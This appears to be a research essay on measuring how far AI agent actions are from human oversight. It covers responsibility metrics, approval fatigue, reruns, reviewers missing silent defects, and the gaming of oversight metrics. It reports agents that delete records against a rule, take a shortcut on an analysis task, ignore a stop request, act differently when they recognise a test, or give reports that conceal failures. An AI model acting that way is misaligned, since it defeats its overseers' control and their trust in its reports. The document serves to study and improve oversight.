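Here *k* concerns how long an observed run remains evidence about an imagined one, not how much a person's input changed the agent's behaviour. Kazemi and colleagues' method also requires the system's transition probabilities, which nobody knows for an agent working with real software, so the manager will usually have to settle for rates over many reruns.

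### The person's share of the uncertainty

Reruns test one input in one situation. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead ask how much of the outcome a person contributes on average. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit. If Z is the action that the person and machine finally take, then

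human responsibility = H(Z given everything the automation measured, inferred and chose) / H(Z)

A manager's responsibility is 0 if she accepts every recommendation, because knowing the recommendation then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and 1 if her decisions have no connection to the recommendations. If a system recommends "delete" half the time and she follows its advice in 90% of cases, whatever the advice is, her responsibility is still 0.47, because a one-in-ten chance of disagreement leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

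A high score doesn't show good judgement, since someone who decided by flipping a coin would score 1. The calculation also needs many decisions made under stable conditions, so it doesn't suit a reviewer who is still learning or getting tired.

Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with help from a red or green signal. The first experiment had 60 students and varied how accurately they and the system could tell good items from bad. The second had 30 less accurate students, who used an accurate system set either to match their priorities or to put much more weight on avoiding missed defects.

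| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

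The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the averages, but two of them were very far off. The model assumes that people use the system's advice optimally, whereas weak students with a good system trusted themselves too much. In the first experiment, their greater influence made the results worse, and they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the signal.

Information theory can also measure the effect of a single input. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents partly by rewarding them for changing one another's actions. They measured each change with KL divergence. The average divergence is the mutual information, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

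If the manager's rule is present in half of the invented runs, knowing whether it is present removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about deletion with one agent but 0.04 bits after two hand-offs. This is an 87% drop, while total variation drops by 60%. Both measures are valid, but total variation is easier to interpret because it is a difference in how often something happens.

### How much information an approval can hold

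An approval can come immediately before an action and contain very little information. If someone approves a share *p* of requests, a decision holds at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

At a 95% approval rate this is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the person approves half.

Real approval rates can be even higher. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, so each decision carries at most 0.19 bits of information. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so each of those decisions can carry up to 0.96 bits, about five times as much. Both figures are upper limits, because decisions contain no information about what people want if they approve without reading or reject at random.

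One refusal in a hundred may be the one that saves the database, but the average number of bits per answer doesn't show this. At a 97% approval rate, a refusal carries about 5 bits and an approval only 0.04. Bits also don't measure stakes, so refusing to let an agent rename a file counts the same as refusing to let it delete 1,200 customer records. Rerunning the agent with the answer reversed would show that a refusal has an influence close to 1, provided the software reliably blocks refused actions.

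But this argument depends on people refusing dangerous requests. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The figure may be too low for people protecting their own work, because the testers had no projects at risk. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it was using to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, a low approval rate for dangerous requests is much better evidence of useful oversight than the fact that people can refuse.

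For a single past decision, the average measure doesn't work at all, because one event can't reveal the underlying probabilities. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two others. One compares the person's beliefs at the time with what they would have believed from the machine's information alone and from their own information alone. If D is a distance between sets of probabilities, then

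human share = D(actual, machine only) / (D(actual, machine only) + D(actual, own only))

The other one measures how reasonable the choice was given what the person knew. The best option scores 1, and an option worse by *u* units of expected benefit scores e^(−u), so a choice one unit worse scores about 0.37.

In the customer-records case, the manager learned about the plan only from the coordinator, and the version she saw didn't mention any deletion. Her share of the information behind the approval was therefore close to 0, even though it was reasonable for her to approve.

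### When reruns mislead

Rerunning an agent can repeat its damage, for example by sending 100 emails to a customer, so the reruns need copies of the database and simulated versions of outside services. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles to restoring the original situation. One partial solution is to stop each rerun when the agent proposes an action. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, does this several times with the user's request visible and several times with it masked, so it can compare the proposed actions without carrying them out. This method can't show what would happen many steps later.

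A copy of an environment may behave differently from the original even when it looks identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed script. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The mismatches arose because the snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original run. The final results were the same in all cases, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem.

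Some inputs also matter only in combination. In a separate part of their experiment, Ying and colleagues found that hiding the limits raised unauthorised actions from 9% to 55% when the agent had a tool for breaking those limits, but had no effect when it didn't. A rule with no measured influence today can therefore have a large influence once someone installs a new tool.

Redundant instructions can hide each other's influence, just as redundant training labels do. If the company's standing instructions repeat the manager's rule and either copy is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, although together they have an influence of 0.57. For a similar problem with an agent's own steps, Shah uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over every possible order. Here, each copy of the rule would get 0.285. The computation grows quickly, since ten inputs have 1,024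 possible combinations, so Shah samples some of the orders. The estimates were accurate in a small artificial model with a known answer, but Shah didn't validate them on real agent failures.

An agent may also recognise a replay as a test. If a copied database returns results instantly or the calendar shows the wrong month, the agent may act more cautiously than it did in the original run. Rerunning it with nothing changed is a partial check for this. If the agent deleted records once in real use but never in 100 unchanged reruns, either the deletion was a rare accident or the replay is missing something that contributed to it. In the invented case, 38 of the 100 unchanged reruns delete records, which is consistent with the original deletion.

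## How people supervise when they are further from the work

What the supervisor knows about the task also changes with distance, but counts, timings and reruns cover only the agent and the input it received. Someone who returns to a task after an hour away knows less about its current state than someone who has just done the last step by hand, and may be slower to notice or correct a mistake. Distance could therefore make failures more common even if the agent works as well at the end of a long run as at the start.

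### What automation does to the person watching it

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her main examples were industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over if something went wrong. Both tasks depend on abilities that people keep only by doing the work.

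Watching is difficult when little happens. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research as evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails.

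Taking over from an automated system requires situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Endsley and Kiris gave the loss of this awareness its usual name, the out-of-the-loop problem. In their 1995 experiment, people's awareness fell as automation increased, and they did worse when they had to resume the task by hand.

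How well people supervise also depends on what they do with their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' awareness worsened under both kinds of automation if they turned to other tasks.

Taking over also requires skill. Bainbridge describes experienced operators who could move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners sent it swinging above and below the target. These skills fade without practice, so a former expert may be a beginner again after years of watching a machine. That person has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the job by doing it.

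The remaining problem is over-reliance. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh described complacency, in which people monitor automation less carefully after it has worked well for a long time. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described automation bias, which leads people to miss a problem because no alert appeared, or to follow bad advice without checking it.

Complacency makes users less likely to catch each mistake, but the number of uncaught mistakes can still fall if the agent improves. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks and its user catches four, which leaves six. If a better agent makes two mistakes and its more relaxed user catches neither, only two remain. The outcome is better unless those two are much more serious than the six.

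### Pooling the experiments

The main quantitative evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, which increases when a machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on a later stage. In medicine, for example, it increases as a machine goes from flagging abnormal symptoms to also diagnosing the illness, then recommending a treatment, and finally carrying it out.

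Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero, and ranked the results in the same way. Conditions counted as tied unless they differed significantly. Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, it is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

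An experiment with three conditions has three pairs to compare. If performance is better in the more automated condition of every pair, tau is 1. If it is better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is 0.33. The researchers averaged tau across the experiments that reported each measure.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
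| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The experiments behind these averages often disagreed, though. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Tau shows only the direction of an effect, so a small but significant drop in performance counts as much as a severe one.

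The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people should keep some role in choosing actions if they may need to take over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a compatible result from a simulated flying task, in which pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon than when the computer did everything.

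Nearly every AI agent is past this boundary, because an agent by definition chooses its own actions. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because, judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of the six measured how well people performed by hand after a breakdown.

### Does the effect apply to experts?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of those four, worse in another, and no different in two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

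*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall, and they handled failures about equally well at every level of automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The automation guided crews through procedures and never broke down. The failures were in the plant's pressure relief system, and an aid that keeps working during an emergency might well improve the response. The awareness questions also asked which readings were important, so an operator could answer correctly from general knowledge without knowing whether a particular valve was open. And the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

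The reply is persuasive about that experiment, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonable to expect in people new to a task but much less certain in professionals.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Unlike breakdowns, failures by AI agents can look like success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. Each person got two correct solutions, two with faults that made a required check fail, and two with silent defects that passed the check. The instructions warned that a program could pass the check and still be wrong.

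One task was to calculate a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
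| Extra checks were too general to help | 23 |
| Extra checks tested a different risk | 5 |
| A check exposed the defect, but the participant didn't realise | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed it | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so a log that recorded only whether a person had reviewed the code would have looked reassuring. Confidence ratings wouldn't have helped either, because in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others, and they spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

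Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had actually performed. Their success rate with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, so the improvement came mostly from better-targeted checks. Practice may explain part of it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. It fits the older research on complacency, and it suggests that one good result may be enough to make a reviewer less careful.

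Everyone in this experiment was close to the work. They had requested the code minutes earlier, could read every line, and decided when it was finished. The experiment shows that being close to the work isn't enough to ensure good supervision, but it can't show that distance makes supervision worse, because it had no group working from further away. The success rate is also specific to these defects, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

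### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. Fieldwork can show what checking an agent involves in real work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it.

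In the auditing example, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed, then averaged those speeds across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

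Auditing like this is slow and can miss errors. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed an agent's work through a wordy list of its steps.

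The monitoring example relies on a much easier check. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as a fly walks. If the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. An expert can check this in seconds without following every step.

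Some errors don't show up in the plot, though. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

To steer the agent, the team had to decide how much to tell it in advance. A short prompt left the agent to choose much of the method, which made its mistaken assumptions easier to see. A long prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper functions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. The team also worried that a long enough prompt would contain most of the solution, so the agent's success would be weak evidence of its ability.

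These few cases come from one laboratory. The team usually examined runs after they had finished, so the monitoring example shows more about what an expert would look for than about how live supervision works. Still, the cases are a good argument that useful supervision depends on knowing where an error would appear. The researcher with the leg plot, for example, could supervise from further away than a beginner reading every message.

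### The case against approving every step

If distance weakens supervision, one possible remedy is to have a person approve every action. The argument against this is that constant approval tires people and adds delay without making the agent safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers rejected fewer of them as a session went on, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

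Checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance lowered overall performance because the operators were making the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

People can let the agent work, monitor it, and intervene when necessary, instead of approving each action. Experienced Claude Code users seem to move in this direction, since they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often.

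Step-by-step approval works only if the person can judge each action from what the prompt shows and sees few enough prompts to read them properly. Any harm must also be visible in a single step. When the research leader's agent kept turning down meetings with students, the harm wasn't visible in any single refusal.

Monitoring from further away works only if trouble becomes visible while there is still time to fix it, and often it becomes visible too late. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the typical gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run, or 40 minutes of an hour's work. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. Someone must also be watching, and the agent must stop when told to, which Summer Yue's agent failed to do.

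Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to provide ways to intervene while neglecting what users need to know and see first. A pause button, for example, is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The criticism applies equally to approval prompts.

A compromise is to ask for approval only before actions that are serious or hard to reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends this, along with checkpoints where uncertainty is high or an action affects other people. In the customer-records case, the manager would have answered one question ("Delete 1,200 records?") instead of 46, and she would probably have noticed it because it concerned the one thing she had forbidden.

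The software must then recognise which actions are serious. This is easier for deleting a database than for sending a message that contains a home address. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether developers do this well. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools, and 37 clearly described how it recorded its actions, but only six made clear where the checkpoints were, and only two made clear how to recover from a mistake. Companies may have controls they don't publish.

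### From control rooms to AI agents

The research on taking over probably matters less for AI agents than for aircraft. A pilot has to keep flying while working out what went wrong, but a user can usually stop a coding agent and take time to read its changes. The −0.34 in the meta-analysis measures how well people perform a task by hand after a breakdown, and many users of agents will never have to do that under time pressure. Agents that run a continuous service are an exception.

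The research on noticing problems carries over better, and speed makes it more relevant. Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than people can. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give fuel injection as an example of a system that runs too fast for people to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. They also doubt that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is meaningful, because even the developers often don't understand the effects, a problem that slowing the agent down wouldn't solve.

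An AI agent can explain itself in ordinary language, which most cockpit instruments cannot do. This could restore some situation awareness if the explanation is accurate and includes the decisions that matter. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' stated reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions and that their reports can conceal failures. They also describe experienced developers who trust an agent's plan to match what it will do. A more promising approach is to use a separate monitor that looks for important choices the agent didn't mention and points the user to the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such monitors.

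Agents can also stop and ask, which could spare people from watching for rare events. But much like Bainbridge's alarms, these questions can fail to come when they are needed, and somebody has to notice that. An agent that doesn't recognise its own error has no reason to ask about it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty, which left users to find the problems themselves.

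Skill loss is the hardest of these effects to judge because it could take years to appear. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, so supervision would suffer if fewer people learned to program well. One person interviewed before that experiment said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything. Mitchell and colleagues think such losses are already happening, and warn that careless approvals could make matters worse if developers train later models on those approvals. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and success at fixing the defects. This is mildly reassuring, but a single laboratory session can't show how years of delegation would affect a person's skills.

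## Putting the measurements together for a single action

An investigator measuring how far the deletion was from the manager's rule has several measurements in different units. A distance profile lists them side by side for one action, without merging them into a single number. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) presents similar profiles for whole AI systems, rating their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately.

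For comparison, suppose the same manager asks an agent at 6 pm to email a sales report to her team at 8 the next morning. The agent saves the job, starts it on schedule and sends the report as its sixth action, without involving any other agent. In reruns, the agent sends the report 90% of the time when her request is included and never when it is left out.

| Measure | Deletion, from her rule | Sales report, from her request |
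|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 2 |
| Hand-offs | 2 | 0 |
| Actions | 60 | 6 |
| Lag | 50 minutes | 14 hours |
| Influence | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | Her rule named deletion, but nobody had reviewed a deletion like this one | She had approved a sample of the same report |

The sales report is further from human input by time, and the deletion is further by every other measure.

### Why a single score depends on its weights

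The simplest way to get one number is a weighted sum. This method divides each measure by the larger of the two values, so the more distant action scores 1. High influence means a short distance, so the method uses 1 minus influence. It leaves out coverage, which here is only a note. It then multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up.

| Scaled measure | Deletion | Sales report |
|---|---|---|
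| Links | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hand-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Actions | 1 | 0.10 |
| Lag | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 − influence | 1 | 0.13 |
| **Score with weights of 0.2 each** | **0.81** | **0.35** |
| **Score with 0.6 for lag and 0.1 for each of the others** | **0.44** | **0.67** |

When all the measures have equal weight, the deletion is much further from human input than the sales report. The sales report is further when lag has more than about 46.5% of the weight and the other measures share the rest equally.

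People usually choose weights by how important each measure seems, but *Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains that weights in a sum like this set how much of one measure makes up for another. With equal weights, one hand-off adds as much distance as seven hours of waiting, while with the second set it adds as much as 70 minutes. Few people would have a firm view on which is right.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns that overlapping measures can count the same thing twice. Here, both hand-offs are counted twice because they are also links.

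The scaling matters as much as the weights. If we divided the lag by a week instead of 14 hours, we would have to give lag about 91% of the weight before the sales report came out further away.

Weights matter less when the measures mostly agree. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) scored nine coding agents on how faithfully they built games from written specifications, by inspecting the code, replaying set scenarios and playing the games. For 30 of the 36 pairs of agents, the same agent ranked higher under any choice of weights. For the other six, the order depended on the weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored higher than GPT-5.5 in the replayed scenarios but lower on the other two measures.

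### When one number is defensible

A single number can still be useful to a company for setting a threshold above which an agent must ask for approval, sorting thousands of actions, or giving its board one figure instead of six rows per action. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives each agent ten trust scores and combines them into one, because ten are hard to compare across many agents. It also keeps the ten scores visible, which is sensible because nobody has yet calibrated its default weights against evidence.

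The main danger is that a good result on one measure hides a terrible result on another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, average an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave out safety, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score can hide them too, because it multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks.

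A headline figure can also be the lowest of several grades, which requires no weights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes grading the evidence about an agent from Level 1 (the company's own description) to Level 3 (independent testing). It grades four aspects separately, including how autonomous the agent is and which actions it may take, and uses the lowest grade as the headline.

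Hours and hand-offs don't share a scale, but a company could set a limit for each measurement and flag any action that exceeds at least one limit. With limits of 24 hours, 50 actions and one hand-off, the deletion would exceed two limits and the sales report would exceed none. Setting the limits still takes value judgements, but nobody has to decide how many hours equal one hand-off.

A weighted score is most defensible for tracking one kind of action over time, if the company fixes the weights in advance, publishes the separate measurements and tests whether other reasonable weights would change the result. Fitting the weights to data on which actions fail would make the score more convincing. Separate scores for different kinds of work may also help. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) never combines its average for tasks a user has started with its average for idle periods. A company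 could likewise score scheduled jobs apart from live sessions, so that overnight waiting didn't dominate the comparison.

The full profile is better for investigating an incident because, unlike a score of 0.81, it helps to identify a remedy. A long lag calls for a fresh check before the agent acts, while influence lost over two hand-offs calls for sending the original rule to every agent.

### Distance measures separation, not need

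Even a perfect distance score wouldn't show how much supervision an action needed. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Claude scored tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy (how independently the agent was acting) and risk (how much harm a mistake could do). Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Few people would choose to supervise the health checks instead of the chemicals, despite the health checks' higher autonomy score. These scores are a model's estimates, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

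Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a useful concept for this problem:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They developed it for AI companies that automate their own research, but it also makes sense for a single action. They define oversight as understanding what is happening and using that understanding to control it. The need for oversight rises with the stakes and with how often the AI makes mistakes. They also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from the oversight it could achieve, since a company may have enough reviewers but not use them.

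A distance profile gives evidence only about the oversight achieved, so distance can grow while the gap shrinks. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people may have had less to correct.

Nobody can do the subtraction literally, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. Chan and colleagues focus on changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level. One metric they propose is how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects, grouped by how closely people reviewed it. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the need for oversight has probably risen.

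### How far is too far?

A simple model shows how stakes and reversibility limit the distance people should tolerate. Suppose a person checks an agent's work every *k* actions, and each check takes *c* minutes. Each action has a small probability *p* of introducing a mistake, and every further action before the next check adds *h* minutes of repair work. On average, a mistake goes unnoticed for about *k*/2 actions, so the cost per action is roughly

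c/k + p·h·k/2

which is lowest when

k = √(2c / (p·h))

Suppose a check takes two minutes, each action has a 1% chance of being a mistake, and each further action after a mistake adds one minute of repair. The best interval between checks is then 20 actions. If each further action adds 100 minutes of repair, the best interval falls to two actions. Making repairs take a hundred times as long therefore cuts the tolerable distance to a tenth.

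Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a fuller model of this trade-off after watching how people find an agent's mistake, correct it and redo the work that followed. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time when agents paused for confirmation at points selected using the model than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the pauses. But the model minimises task time, which is the wrong goal if a mistake could leak someone's address.

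Both models also assume that people can repair a mistake. If they can't, the check has to come before the action. Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of action largely by how hard they are to reverse. Drafting an email for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. They point out that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data carries less risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Yet the wire transfer would be far closer to human feedback by almost any measure.

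*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that it matters how easily someone can verify the result. A program can check a formal proof, so the distance from human input matters little, but open-ended research may need expensive human review.

The deletion needed a decision from the manager immediately beforehand, because the records were valuable, the database kept deleted records for only 24 hours and she had reserved that decision for herself. Instead, she had approved a plan 46 actions earlier that didn't mention deletion, so her oversight fell far short of what was needed. The sales report needed very little oversight, and approving a sample probably provided enough. But if the same report went to a client and contained other clients' prices, it would need much more oversight, even though its counts, lag and influence would be the same.

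### Gaming the measure

If a regulator or manager made short distance a target, companies could reach it without improving oversight. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes an index that would instead favor longer distance, because it subtracts a penalty for the human oversight an agent requires from the value the agent delivers. A developer could raise that score by removing any check whose benefit didn't appear in the measured value.

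The easiest way to shorten the distance is to collect approvals that nobody thinks about. If the coordinator asked "Continue?" every five minutes and the manager always clicked yes, the lag since her last approval would never exceed five minutes. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew, and time pressure also affected how closely they supervised it. Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an action, because it may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Someone asked to approve an email attachment, for example, may need to know what an earlier step put in the file.

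To check for empty approvals, Hsu and colleagues suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest showing reviewers deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks from running, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers appear to approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings claim.

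The planted errors are probably the best of these checks, because a company could lengthen review times by disabling the button for ten seconds. But it takes time to plant enough errors for a precise estimate, since catching 12 of 20 gives a rate of 60% with a 95% margin of about 21 percentage points. Dissanayake and colleagues concluded that no single indicator shows whether someone is overseeing an agent, which is a reason to use several checks together.

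An approval should therefore reset the clock only if it came before the action, the prompt showed what the action would do, and the reviewers have a decent record of catching planted errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has notified the person without giving them any control.

A developer could also lower the action count by bundling several actions into one tool call. Bundling distorts existing metrics too, such as the autonomy index in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which is 1 minus the number of human interventions divided by the number of steps. Five interventions in 50 steps give an index of 0.90. If the agent did the same work in ten larger steps, the index would fall to 0.50, even though nobody had supervised it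 more closely.

Bundling also makes approvals less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a short, routine-looking command. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper examined, 31 involved approval prompts that gave users too little information.

The remedy is to count effects as well as calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) counts file writes, database changes and other external side effects as actions, alongside tool calls, approval decisions and delegation requests. Ideally, these counts should come from the system the agent changed, since the agent's log may show only the call. The deletion is a bundle because a single call removed 1,200 records.

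Hand-offs can disappear in a similar way. If the coordinator's developer wrapped the cleaning and database agents in a tool called "clean_records", the coordinator's log would show one tool call and no hand-offs. This can happen by accident, because a developer may not know that a supplier's tool contains an agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

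One check is to require a record each time one agent passes work to another, including inside a tool. The record could name the sender, the recipient, the permissions passed on and the human request behind the task. An auditor could compare these records with the bills from model providers. Billed model calls that match no agent in the records would suggest a hidden hand-off, though the auditor would miss calls that an outside supplier paid for.

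### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the deletion. Its last column is based on the work of Hsu and colleagues, who record whether each entry in their profiles comes from a measurement, the system's configuration, a document or someone's statement, or is absent. An absent entry shouldn't count as zero.

| Field | Entry for the deletion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event chosen | Her rule at minute 0, "delete nothing without my approval". Also her approval, at minute 12, of a plan that mentioned no deletion | Message log |
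| Counts | 4 links, 2 hand-offs and 60 actions since the rule; 3 links, 2 hand-offs and 46 actions since the approval | Agent log |
| Clocks | Lag of 50 minutes from the rule and 38 from the approval; noticed after 6 hours; undo window of 24 hours | Logs and database settings |
| Influence | 0.23, with a 95% range of 0.10 to 0.36. Agents deleted records in 61 of 100 reruns without the rule and 38 of 100 with it | Measured in reruns |
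| Coverage | The rule named deletion, but the approved plan did not. No comparison with the training data | Documents; training comparison absent |
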